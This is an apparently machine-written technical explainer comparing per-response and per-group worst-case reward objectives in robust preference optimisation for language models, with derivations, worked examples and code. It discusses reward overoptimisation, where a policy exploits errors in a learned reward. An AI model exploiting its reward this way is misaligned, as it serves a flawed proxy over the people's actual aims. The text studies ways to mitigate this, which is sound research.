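# Worst-case reward per response and worst-case reward per group in robust preference optimisation

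## Preference training and the need for a worst case

Robust preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model against several reward functions at once, so that the model does tolerably under the least favourable of them. It developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of steering a language model, after its initial training on text, towards answers that people like. Ordinary RLHF uses a single reward function. Researchers have wanted more than one because learned rewards contain errors and because people want different things. Both reasons lead to the advice to "optimise the worst case", which has more than one meaning.

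### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The model produces two responses to a prompt and a person marks the better one. Many such judgements make up a preference dataset. Comparisons are the usual format because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they specify it.

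Training needs numbers, though, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r(x,y1)) / [exp(r(x,y1)) + exp(r(x,y2))] = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance.

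A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the winner of a comparison and y⁻ is the loser, this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Such constants are harmless with one reward function, but they can determine which reward is lowest when somebody takes the minimum of several functions.

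### Reward less a penalty

The policy π is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the reference policy π0 is the model it starts from. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π0 seldom produces. Rafailov and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A large β means a strong penalty. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write β for the inverse.)

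This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The number Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution π* is optimal because, for any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with probability 0.8 under π0 and reward 1, and B with probability 0.2 and reward 2. The odds of B against A start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). The probability of B rises from 0.20 to only 0.23 with β = 5, but to 0.40 with β = 1 and 0.65 with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the probability of A is close to zero. At β = 1, always answering B would be a poor policy despite the higher reward. The penalty would be 1.61, leaving a net score of 0.39, compared with 1.20 without training and 1.30 for the optimum.

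Z(x) is a sum over every string a language model might produce, which is infeasible to compute, so developers usually approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them, subtracts the penalty and adjusts the policy slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the exact solution backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

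r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from any difference between two rewards, and differences are all that Bradley-Terry needs. The two-response case confirms it. At β = 1 the log-ratio of new to old probability is 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A, and the difference is 1, which is the reward gap. A policy therefore carries an implicit reward function, and the comparisons can train the policy directly. The DPO loss is the average of

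−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)) ).

Each training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with a larger adjustment when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's output beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement-learning loop, but it still assumes that one reward function generated all the comparisons.

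### One true reward, estimated with error

Even if that assumption holds, the reward model is only an estimate from limited data, and a policy trained to maximise this estimate will produce responses whose reward is overestimated. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the proxies with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Under both methods the gold reward rose and then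 fell. As a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, it followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where a and b are fitted constants. The gold reward improved with larger proxies and with more comparisons to train them on. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

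Selection is part of the mechanism. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of a response's proxy score above the mean reflects higher true reward. Harder selection still increases true reward in this model, but by less than it increases the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the decline they saw needs a further cause, such as a different distribution of errors.

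Adding preference data improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit in a simplified model: the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested how the gain depends on data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm fitted the peak gold reward closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although the plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Over that range, the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grows by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so they are more informative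 about the quality of the reward estimates than about any training algorithm.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no proxy reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates under DPO-type methods follow the same formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO.

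One way to handle estimation error is to use a reward ensemble, a set of reward models trained to estimate the same reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data with different random seeds. When the models disagree about a response, at least some of them are wrong. Taking the lowest of the five scores is cautious because it overrates a response only if all five models do.

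### Groups with different rewards

Preference training can harm a minority even when the labels contain no mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American school-leavers apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot give less of this information. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant.

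An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of customers prefer response A, without the grant, by a reward gap of 1, and 20% prefer response B, with the grant, by a gap of 5. A customer from the first group picks A 73% of the time, and one from the second group picks it 0.7% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007, or about 59% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those data gives A an advantage of 0.35, but the customers' actual average reward is 0.2 higher for B. If π0 gives the two responses equal probability, a policy trained on the fitted reward at β = 0.1 produces A 97% of the time.

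The fit averages choice probabilities, which hide how strongly people prefer one response to another. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the pooled preference as the sum of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data, and shows that the usual loss is lowest when the model's predictions match that sum. Someone who strongly prefers B can do no more than pick it every time, so raising the minority's gap from 5 to 50 would leave A's pooled share at 58%. "The majority wins" is therefore a fair summary when the majority's members choose fairly consistently, but it isn't an exact rule. If the majority's gap shrank from 1 to 0.1, A would win only 42% of the pooled comparisons, and the minority would prevail.

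With three or more responses, the fit also becomes a compromise, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry groups cannot in general come from a single Bradley-Terry reward, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero forces each response's predicted win rate against the pool of alternatives to equal its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the fitted reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

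Borda count rewards broad acceptability. Shirali and colleagues give the case of three equally common types of reader. One strongly wants long summaries, one strongly wants short ones, and the third mildly likes a medium length. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one, but Borda count ranks the medium summary first because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival. DPO fits the same model and produces the same ranking. Some developers go further and replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, which removes the minority's preferences from the data. Halpern and colleagues describe this practice as common.

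### Telling error from disagreement

A developer cannot tell from pooled comparisons which of the two problems they have. If 73 annotators in 100 choose B over A, they may all share a reward gap of 1 and choose somewhat noisily, or 73 may be certain of B and 27 certain of A. Both cases produce the same dataset. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%, and they imitate it by flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which amounts to treating all disagreement as noise. Halpern and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise when people's values differ.

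Knowing who gave each label would separate the two. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that many Bradley-Terry comparisons from one person would recover that person's rewards up to a constant, but that unlabelled users who may give only one comparison each cannot be sorted into groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that pooled choices need not even identify the population's average reward. Their method assumes that the system can observe which groups a user belongs to. Shirali and colleagues get a partial correction using only pairs of labels known to come from the same person.

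Better data reduces disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, because they all estimate the same reward. When two groups want opposite things, better data only makes the estimate of their conflict more precise. Taking the worst case over an ensemble guards against a response that looks good by mistake, while taking it over groups protects any one group from faring badly overall.

### Where the minimum goes

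Coste and colleagues take the lowest reward for each response. Researchers concerned with groups usually average within each group before taking the worst case. For example, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) computes each group's average training loss and minimises the largest. One can apply either operation to any collection of reward functions, whether they estimate one reward or represent different people's rewards.

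Taking the minimum for each response means scoring each response by the lowest reward that any reward function assigns it, then training the policy to maximise the average score. Taking the minimum after averaging means computing the policy's average reward under each reward function, then training the policy to maximise the lowest of those averages.

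## The two objectives written out

Both objectives use the same ingredients: reward functions r_1 to r_K, a reference policy π0 and a KL penalty with weight β. Let E_x stand for the average over prompts and E_y for the average over the responses that π gives to a prompt. The per-response objective is

E_x E_y [ min_k r_k(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π0),

and the group objective is

min_k [ E_x E_y r_k(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π0).

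Between them lies the per-prompt objective, in which the minimum comes after the average over responses but separately for each prompt:

E_x [ min_k E_y r_k(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π0).

Training searches for the policy that maximises the chosen objective. Papers write the penalty either inside or outside the minimum, and the two forms are equivalent because the penalty is the same for every reward function. Moving an average across the minimum, however, does change the objective.

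Coste and colleagues use the per-response form with their reward ensemble. Chakraborty and colleagues propose the group form, which they take from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses the per-prompt form to steer a model while it generates text, without retraining it.

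All three formulas assume that the reward functions share one distribution of prompts. If each group of users has its own distribution, r_k is averaged over the prompts of group k, and the inequalities below may not hold.

### What the adversary knows

Each formula describes a game against an adversary who knows the policy and picks the reward function used to score it, aiming for a low score. Under the per-response objective, the adversary sees the model's response and then picks the reward function that scores it lowest. In robust optimisation, the adversary's set of choices is called rectangular when it allows a new choice for every prompt and response. Under the per-prompt objective, the adversary sees the prompt but must pick before seeing the response. Under the group objective, the adversary must pick one reward function for all prompts and responses before seeing any of them.

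Suppose two prompts are equally common and a policy gives two equally likely responses to each. On the first prompt, one response scores 1 under r_1 and 0 under r_2, and the other scores 0.2 under r_1 and 0.6 under r_2. On the second prompt, the two reward functions swap scores. The per-response adversary picks the lower score for each response, 0 or 0.2, so the policy averages 0.1. The per-prompt adversary picks r_2 on the first prompt, where the average is 0.3 under r_2 and 0.6 under r_1, and r_1 on the second, so the policy averages 0.3. Both reward functions average 0.45 across the two prompts, so the group adversary cannot lower the policy's average below 0.45.

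The adversary can also pick more often than once per prompt. Son and colleagues generate a response in blocks of text, and their adversary picks again before each block, knowing the prompt and the text so far. When a block is a whole response, this is the per-prompt game. Shorter blocks give the adversary more information.

One can also charge the adversary for being harsh. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight the ensemble's scores for each response, but at a cost that grows with the distance from equal weights. If τ is the price per unit of KL divergence, the resulting reward is

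−τ log [ (1/K) Σ_k exp(−r_k(x,y)/τ) ].

For a response that two models score 1 and 0, this gives 0.49 at τ = 10, nearly the mean, and 0.07 at τ = 0.1, nearly the minimum. As τ falls to zero, the result approaches the per-response minimum. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to β for simplicity, though they note that the two parameters serve different purposes and need not be equal.

### The per-response value is never higher

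For any policy, the per-response objective is at most the per-prompt objective, which is at most the group objective. This follows from the definitions alone.

*Proof.* Pick any one reward function r_j. For every prompt and response, min_k r_k(x,y) ≤ r_j(x,y). Averaging both sides over prompts and responses preserves the inequality:

E_x E_y [ min_k r_k(x,y) ] ≤ E_x E_y r_j(x,y).

The left side does not depend on j, so the inequality holds for whichever r_j has the lowest average, and the right side is then the group value. Subtracting the same penalty from both sides completes the argument. The per-prompt value lies between the two because the same reasoning applies first to the responses to one prompt and then across prompts.

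For the equality condition, let r_j be the reward function with the lowest overall average. The gap between the group value and the per-response value is

E_x E_y [ r_j(x,y) − min_k r_k(x,y) ].

The quantity in brackets is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for almost every pair of a prompt and the policy's response. The two values are therefore equal exactly when a single reward function is lowest, or tied for lowest, on almost every such pair.

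The inequality holds for each policy, so it also holds between the best attainable values of the two objectives. But it only compares the objectives' values, so a developer can't use it to determine which objective trains the better model.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for an infinite set of reward functions. In its method, AdvPO, the reward is a linear function of e(x,y), the reward model's last-layer vector, and the adversary may choose any coefficients within a confidence region around the estimated ones. The paper proves that AdvPO, in which the adversary chooses the coefficients once for the whole policy, is less conservative than penalising each sample's uncertainty.

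When the confidence region is a ball of radius b, the lowest possible reward for one response is its estimated reward minus b‖e(x,y)‖. Taking the worst case for each response subtracts b times the average length of the vectors e(x,y). Taking it once for the whole group subtracts b times the length of the average vector, which is never a larger amount. For example, if two equally likely responses have vectors of length 1 pointing in opposite directions, the per-response method subtracts b and the per-group method subtracts nothing, because any error that raises one response's estimated reward lowers the other's by the same amount.

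### The best per-response policy

The closed forms below assume an unrestricted policy, one free to assign any probabilities to the responses that π0 can produce.

*Derivation.* The minimum in the per-response objective sits inside both averages, so min_k r_k(x,y) is just another reward function. The problem is then ordinary RLHF, which has a known exact solution. Substituting the lowest reward gives

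π_resp(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp( min_k r_k(x,y)/β ),

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities for each prompt scaled to sum to one. The best value of the objective is β E_x log Σ_y π0(y|x) exp(min_k r_k(x,y)/β).

Both formulas follow from the identity behind the ordinary RLHF solution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof for finite sets of responses, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) extends it to infinite sets with bounded rewards. Both also show that the solution is unique.

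In this formula, the factor exp(min_k r_k/β) is the smallest of the factors exp(r_k/β), and π0 exp(r_k/β) is, up to scale, the policy one would get by training on r_k alone. A response is therefore likely under π_resp only if it is likely under every one of these single-reward policies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) build a method on this fact in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the preference data and rescale each policy by a factor that depends on the prompt, which fixes the constant that DPO leaves undetermined in each implicit reward. They then give each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of the rescaled policies assigns it.

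### The best group policy

The group objective needs more work because it takes the minimum after averaging the rewards. This means it isn't initially defined by a single reward function, but a fixed weighted average of the reward functions turns out to serve as one.

*Derivation.* First replace the choice of one reward function with a choice of weights λ_1 to λ_K, non-negative and summing to one. For a fixed policy this makes no difference. A weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term, and the adversary can reach the smallest term by giving it all the weight. The problem becomes to find max_π min_λ L(π,λ), where

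L(π,λ) = Σ_k λ_k E_x E_y r_k(x,y) − β KL(π‖π0).

Next, exchange the maximum and the minimum. In general this can raise the value, since the policy now gets to respond to weights that the adversary has already announced. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved and Sion generalised, guarantees that the value stays the same here. Son and colleagues check its conditions for the per-prompt game, and the same reasoning covers the group game:

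- L is linear in the weights, and the possible weights form a closed, bounded and convex set.
- L is concave in the policy, because average reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex.
- The policies form a convex set, because any probabilistic mixture of two unrestricted policies is another one.

With the weights fixed, the inner problem is again ordinary RLHF, now with the reward Σ_k λ_k r_k. Its best value is

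F(λ) = β E_x log Σ_y π0(y|x) exp( Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y)/β ).

The worst-case weights are the λ that minimises F, and the group policy is the corresponding exponential solution:

π_group(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp( Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y)/β ).

F is convex and has only K variables, however many responses the model can write. The sum over responses still has too many terms to compute exactly, so Son and colleagues estimate it from samples. For the per-prompt objective, the same derivation applies to each prompt separately and gives weights λ(x) that vary with the prompt, whereas the group objective allows only one set of weights for all prompts.

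At the worst-case weights, all reward functions with positive weight have the same average under the policy for those weights, and no reward function has a lower average. This follows because the derivative of F with respect to λ_k is the average of r_k under that policy. If one reward function had a lower average than another with positive weight, the adversary could lower F by shifting weight towards the first. Because F is convex, any weights that meet this condition are worst-case weights. A developer who has trained against fixed weights can test them by comparing average rewards, provided that training came close to the optimum.

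The weights also depend on the penalty strength β. As β grows, the policy stays closer to π0, and F approaches the weighted sum of the average rewards under π0. The adversary minimises that sum by putting all the weight on the reward function with the lowest average, unless there is a tie. Suppose one prompt has two responses, equally likely under π0, with r_1 = (1, 0) and r_2 = (0, 0.5). For β above about 0.72, r_2 gets all the weight. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.29 on r_1 and 0.71 on r_2.

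Son and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which a strong penalty spreads the weights and a weak one concentrates them on a single objective. The example shows that this pattern does not always hold for the exact weights. It may hold for the weights their algorithm computes, because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which are small when the penalty is strong.

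Exchanging the maximum and minimum can fail when policies are limited to those a particular network can represent, because that set need not be convex. For example, suppose a model can only answer "always A" or "always B", with no penalty, where r_1 gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and r_2 does the reverse. Each policy has a lowest average reward of 0. But if the adversary must choose its weights on r_1 and r_2 first, its best choice is equal weights, and the model gets 0.5. The closed forms describe the target of training, which a real network may only approximate.

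### The disagreement gap

The two closed forms differ only in the reward inside the exponential. One uses the lowest reward, and the other uses the average reward under the worst-case weights. Define the disagreement gap as the difference between them:

D(x,y) = Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y) − min_k r_k(x,y).

D is never negative. It is zero when every reward function with positive weight gives the response the same score and no other reward function gives a lower one.

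*Derivation.* Rearranging the definition gives min_k r_k(x,y) = Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y) − D(x,y). Putting this into the formula for the per-response policy gives

π_resp(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp( Σ_k λ_k r_k(x,y)/β ) exp( −D(x,y)/β ).

The first two factors on the right are proportional to the group policy, so

π_resp(y|x) ∝ π_group(y|x) exp( −D(x,y)/β ).

Optimising the lowest reward for each response is therefore equivalent to starting from the group policy and cutting the probability of responses on which the reward functions disagree. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 divides a response's weight by 2.7 before renormalisation, and a gap of 0.5 divides it by 148.

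The worst-case weights may not be unique, for instance when two reward functions are identical. The group policy is still unique, so different choices of these weights can change D only by an amount that is the same for all responses to a prompt, and renormalisation removes that amount.

The same substitution shows that the best per-response value equals the best group value plus β E_x log E[exp(−D(x,y)/β)], where the inner average is over responses from the group policy. The added term is zero or negative, as the inequality requires.

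### One prompt, three responses

Take a single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3 under π0. Let β = 0.1 and

r_1 = (1, 0, 0.4), r_2 = (0, 1, 0.4).

The response that scores highest under each reward function scores zero under the other, while C gets a modest score under both. With only one prompt, the per-prompt and group objectives are identical.

The lowest rewards of responses A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.4. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives weights of 1, 1 and e⁴, which is about 54.6. The per-response policy therefore gives C a probability of 54.6/56.6, or 0.96, and splits the remainder equally between A and B.

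For the group policy, the worst-case weights are 1/2 each, because F is convex and swapping the two reward functions leaves the problem unchanged. F is 0.476 at these weights, compared with 0.890 when all the weight is on one reward function. The weighted rewards for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing them by 0.1 and exponentiating gives 148.4, 148.4 and 54.6. The policy therefore gives A and B a probability of 148.4/351.4, or 0.42, each, and C a probability of 0.16.

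The disagreement gap connects the two results. It is 0.5 for A and B, and 0 for C. Multiplying 0.422 by e⁻⁵ leaves 0.0028 for each of A and B, while C stays at 0.155. Renormalising gives C 0.96 again.

The single-reward policies give another check. Training on r_1 alone would produce A, B and C with probabilities of 0.9975, 0.00005 and 0.0025, and training on r_2 alone would swap the figures for A and B. The lower probabilities for the three responses are 0.00005, 0.00005 and 0.0025, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the per-response policy. The group policy is the rescaled geometric mean of the two single-reward policies, because averaging rewards inside an exponential is equivalent to taking a geometric mean.

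The following table gives the full results, including those for the untrained reference policy. The average reward is the same under r_1 and r_2 in every row.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Average of the lowest reward | KL penalty | Per-response objective | Group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| Per-response | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.386 | 0.092 | 0.294 | 0.311 |
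| Group | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.484 | 0.062 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.476 |

Each trained policy is the exact optimum for its own objective, but on the other objective it scores lower than the reference policy it was trained from. The lower scores are therefore not due to poor optimisation. On the group objective, the per-response policy scores 0.311 and the reference scores 0.467. On the per-response objective, the group policy scores 0.054 and the reference scores 0.133.

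### Telling the objectives apart in a formula or code

Descriptions of both objectives use words such as "worst-case", "robust" and "max-min", so a reader has to check what the minimum is taken over. In the per-response objective, it is taken over the scores of a single response to a prompt. In the group objective, it is taken over averages that cover all prompts. If each average covers only the responses to one prompt, the objective is per-prompt. When a formula takes the minimum over weights instead, weights that stay fixed across prompts and responses indicate the group objective.

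A method's purpose does not reliably indicate where its objective places the minimum. AdvPO addresses errors in a reward model and does not involve groups of people, yet Zhang and colleagues place the minimum outside the averages, as in the group objective.

A paper's formula can also differ from its training procedure. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) define their measure of robustness with the minimum outside the average over responses. Their experiments use a reward model with five heads (output layers on a shared network that each produce a score), and they describe PPO training on the minimum reward. In one test, they draw a random score from every head and use the lowest as the reward. These descriptions fit the per-response objective, whose value is never higher than that of their formula.

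In code, the two objectives differ in the order of the minimum and the mean. Let `rewards` be a PyTorch array with one row per response and one column per reward function. Then `rewards.amin(dim=1).mean()` takes the lowest score in each row and averages the results, which estimates the reward part of the per-response objective. The group objective instead uses `rewards.mean(dim=0).min()`, which averages each column and takes the lowest average. For two rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first expression gives 0 and the second gives 0.5.

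Training code may not contain such a one-line expression, because many algorithms pick a reward function and then update the policy on it. In each round, Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and runs a PPO update on that group's reward function. All responses in an update therefore share one reward function, whereas under the per-response objective the reward function can differ between responses in the same batch.

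If code for the per-group objective estimates the averages from a batch of one response, it computes the per-response objective, because the lowest average is then the lowest score of that response. In larger batches, the lowest sample average still tends to fall below the lowest true average, because the minimum favours reward functions whose sample averages happen to be low. Under the group policy in the three-response example, the lowest true average is 0.48. The expected lowest batch average is 0.06 with one response, 0.24 with two and about 0.44 with 64.

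## Which guarantee each objective gives

Whether to take the minimum per response or per group depends on what the reward functions represent. If they are several estimates of one true reward, a developer needs to know whether the trained policy is as good as its score. If they are the rewards of different groups of people, each may be correct for its own group, and the developer has to decide what counts as treating the groups fairly.

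### Estimates of one true reward

Let r* be the true reward, measured from the same zero point as the estimates. The true objective is E_x E_y r*(x,y) − β KL(π‖π0). Each worst-case objective is a lower bound on the true objective under a different condition.

The per-response objective is at most the true objective for every policy if, for every prompt and response, at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the reward. It need not be the same member each time.

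*Proof.* The lowest score cannot exceed the score from the member that does not overestimate, so min_k r_k(x,y) ≤ r*(x,y) for every prompt and response. Averaging preserves the inequality, and the penalty is the same on both sides.

Coste and colleagues give this condition, without a formal proof, as their reason for using the lowest score, and they warn that the caution can reduce performance. The cost has a limit. Write J* for the true objective and J_resp for the per-response objective. For any other policy π,

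J*(π_resp) ≥ J_resp(π_resp) ≥ J_resp(π) = J*(π) − E_x E_y [ r*(x,y) − min_k r_k(x,y) ],

where the last average is over π's responses. The trained policy can therefore fall short of π by at most the average amount by which the lowest score underrates π's responses. If the lowest score is accurate on the responses of π0, for instance, training cannot leave the model worse than it started.

The group objective is guaranteed to be at most the true objective for a given policy if at least one member's average reward over that policy's responses is no higher than the true average.

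*Proof.* The lowest average is at most the average from that member, which is at most the true average. Subtracting the penalty from both sides proves the claim.

This condition concerns one policy, and training changes the policy, so a developer who confirms the condition on responses from π0 can't assume that it still holds at the end of training. It holds for every policy if the true reward is one of the members or, more generally, if some fixed weighted average of the members never overestimates the true reward of a response.

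For a single prompt with finitely many responses, the lowest average error among the members is at most zero for every policy only if some fixed weighted average of the members overestimates no response. To prove this, let d_k = r_k − r* be the error of member k. If the lowest average error is at most zero for every policy, then max_π min_λ Σ_k λ_k E_y d_k ≤ 0, where the weights λ_k are non-negative and sum to one. The minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum, so some fixed weights make the weighted error at most zero on average for every policy. This includes policies that always give the same response, so the weighted average overestimates no response. With several prompts, the condition is not necessary, because an underestimate on one prompt can offset an overestimate on another.

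The per-response guarantee assumes only that the true reward is a weighted average of the ensemble members' rewards, with weights that may change with every response. This is a much weaker assumption than the per-group guarantee makes, but it gives only a lower bound on the true reward.

### Scattered errors

The earlier prompt with three responses shows the difference if we treat its two reward functions, (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4), as two estimates of one true reward. The per-response policy mostly answers C, and the group policy mostly answers A or B. When the conditions hold, the averages worked out earlier imply that the true reward before the penalty is at least 0.386 for the per-response policy and at least 0.484 for the group policy. The table gives each policy's average true reward in three cases compatible with the same scores.

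| True reward of A, B, C | Errors in the estimates | Reference policy | Per-response policy (bound 0.386) | Group policy (bound 0.484) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.4 | Each member overrates one response | 0.133 | 0.386 | 0.062 |
| 1, 0, 0.4 | r_1 is correct | 0.467 | 0.404 | 0.484 |
| 1, 1, 0.4 | Each member underrates one response | 0.800 | 0.421 | 0.907 |

In the top row, r_1 overrates A and r_2 overrates B, but at least one member scores each response correctly, so the per-response guarantee holds. The group guarantee fails because each member's average includes its own mistake. Both members give the group policy an average of 0.484, but its true average is 0.062, less than half that of the untrained model.

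The worst-case weights here are equal, so the group objective produces the same policy as training on the ensemble's mean score. Coste and colleagues do not consider the mean a cautious objective, because one faulty member can raise it. The group objective has the same weakness whenever the faults are spread evenly enough across members that no single one looks worst.

If r_1 is correct, both guarantees hold and the group policy does better. If the members' errors are underestimates, the per-response policy gets less than half the reward of the group policy and does much worse than the untrained model. Its guarantee still holds, but a guaranteed reward of 0.386 is of little use because the model had 0.8 before training.

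Using the lowest score in an ensemble underestimates the reward even when each member's estimates are right on average. If the members have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the lowest score is on average 0.56s below the truth for two members, 1.16s for five and 1.54s for ten. Deducting the same amount from every response would not change the policy, but s is usually larger for unfamiliar responses. With five members, a response with s = 1 loses about 1.05 more than one with s = 0.1, so its true reward must be at least that much higher for it to score higher on average.

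Neither objective protects against an error that all the members share. If each of five members independently has an even chance of overrating a given response, all five will overrate about 3% of responses, and training will steer the policy towards those responses. Members trained on the same data probably share more errors than that. The per-response bound weakens by the average overestimate that remains after taking the minimum.

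For an ordinary reward ensemble, the per-response objective is the safer default. The members differ because of chance variation in training, and there is little reason to think any one of them is right for every response. The group objective suits a set of rival hypotheses, such as three candidate formulas for weighing accuracy against brevity, when the developer believes one of them is correct for every response but does not know which.

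### Equal expectations or equal outcomes

When each reward function belongs to a group of people, the value of the group objective is a lower bound on every group's average reward minus the penalty. The value of the per-response objective is a smaller lower bound, but it also holds for the average reward if every response goes to the group that likes it least.

Economists have long argued over a similar choice. They call an assessment *ex ante* if it is based on people's prospects before chance decides the outcome, and *ex post* if it is based on what people end up with. In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that individuals and society all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is.

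In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to Harsanyi's assumptions with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) describe in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, and it can either give the good to one of them or toss a coin. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the two policies are equally good because exactly one citizen gets the good either way. But many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

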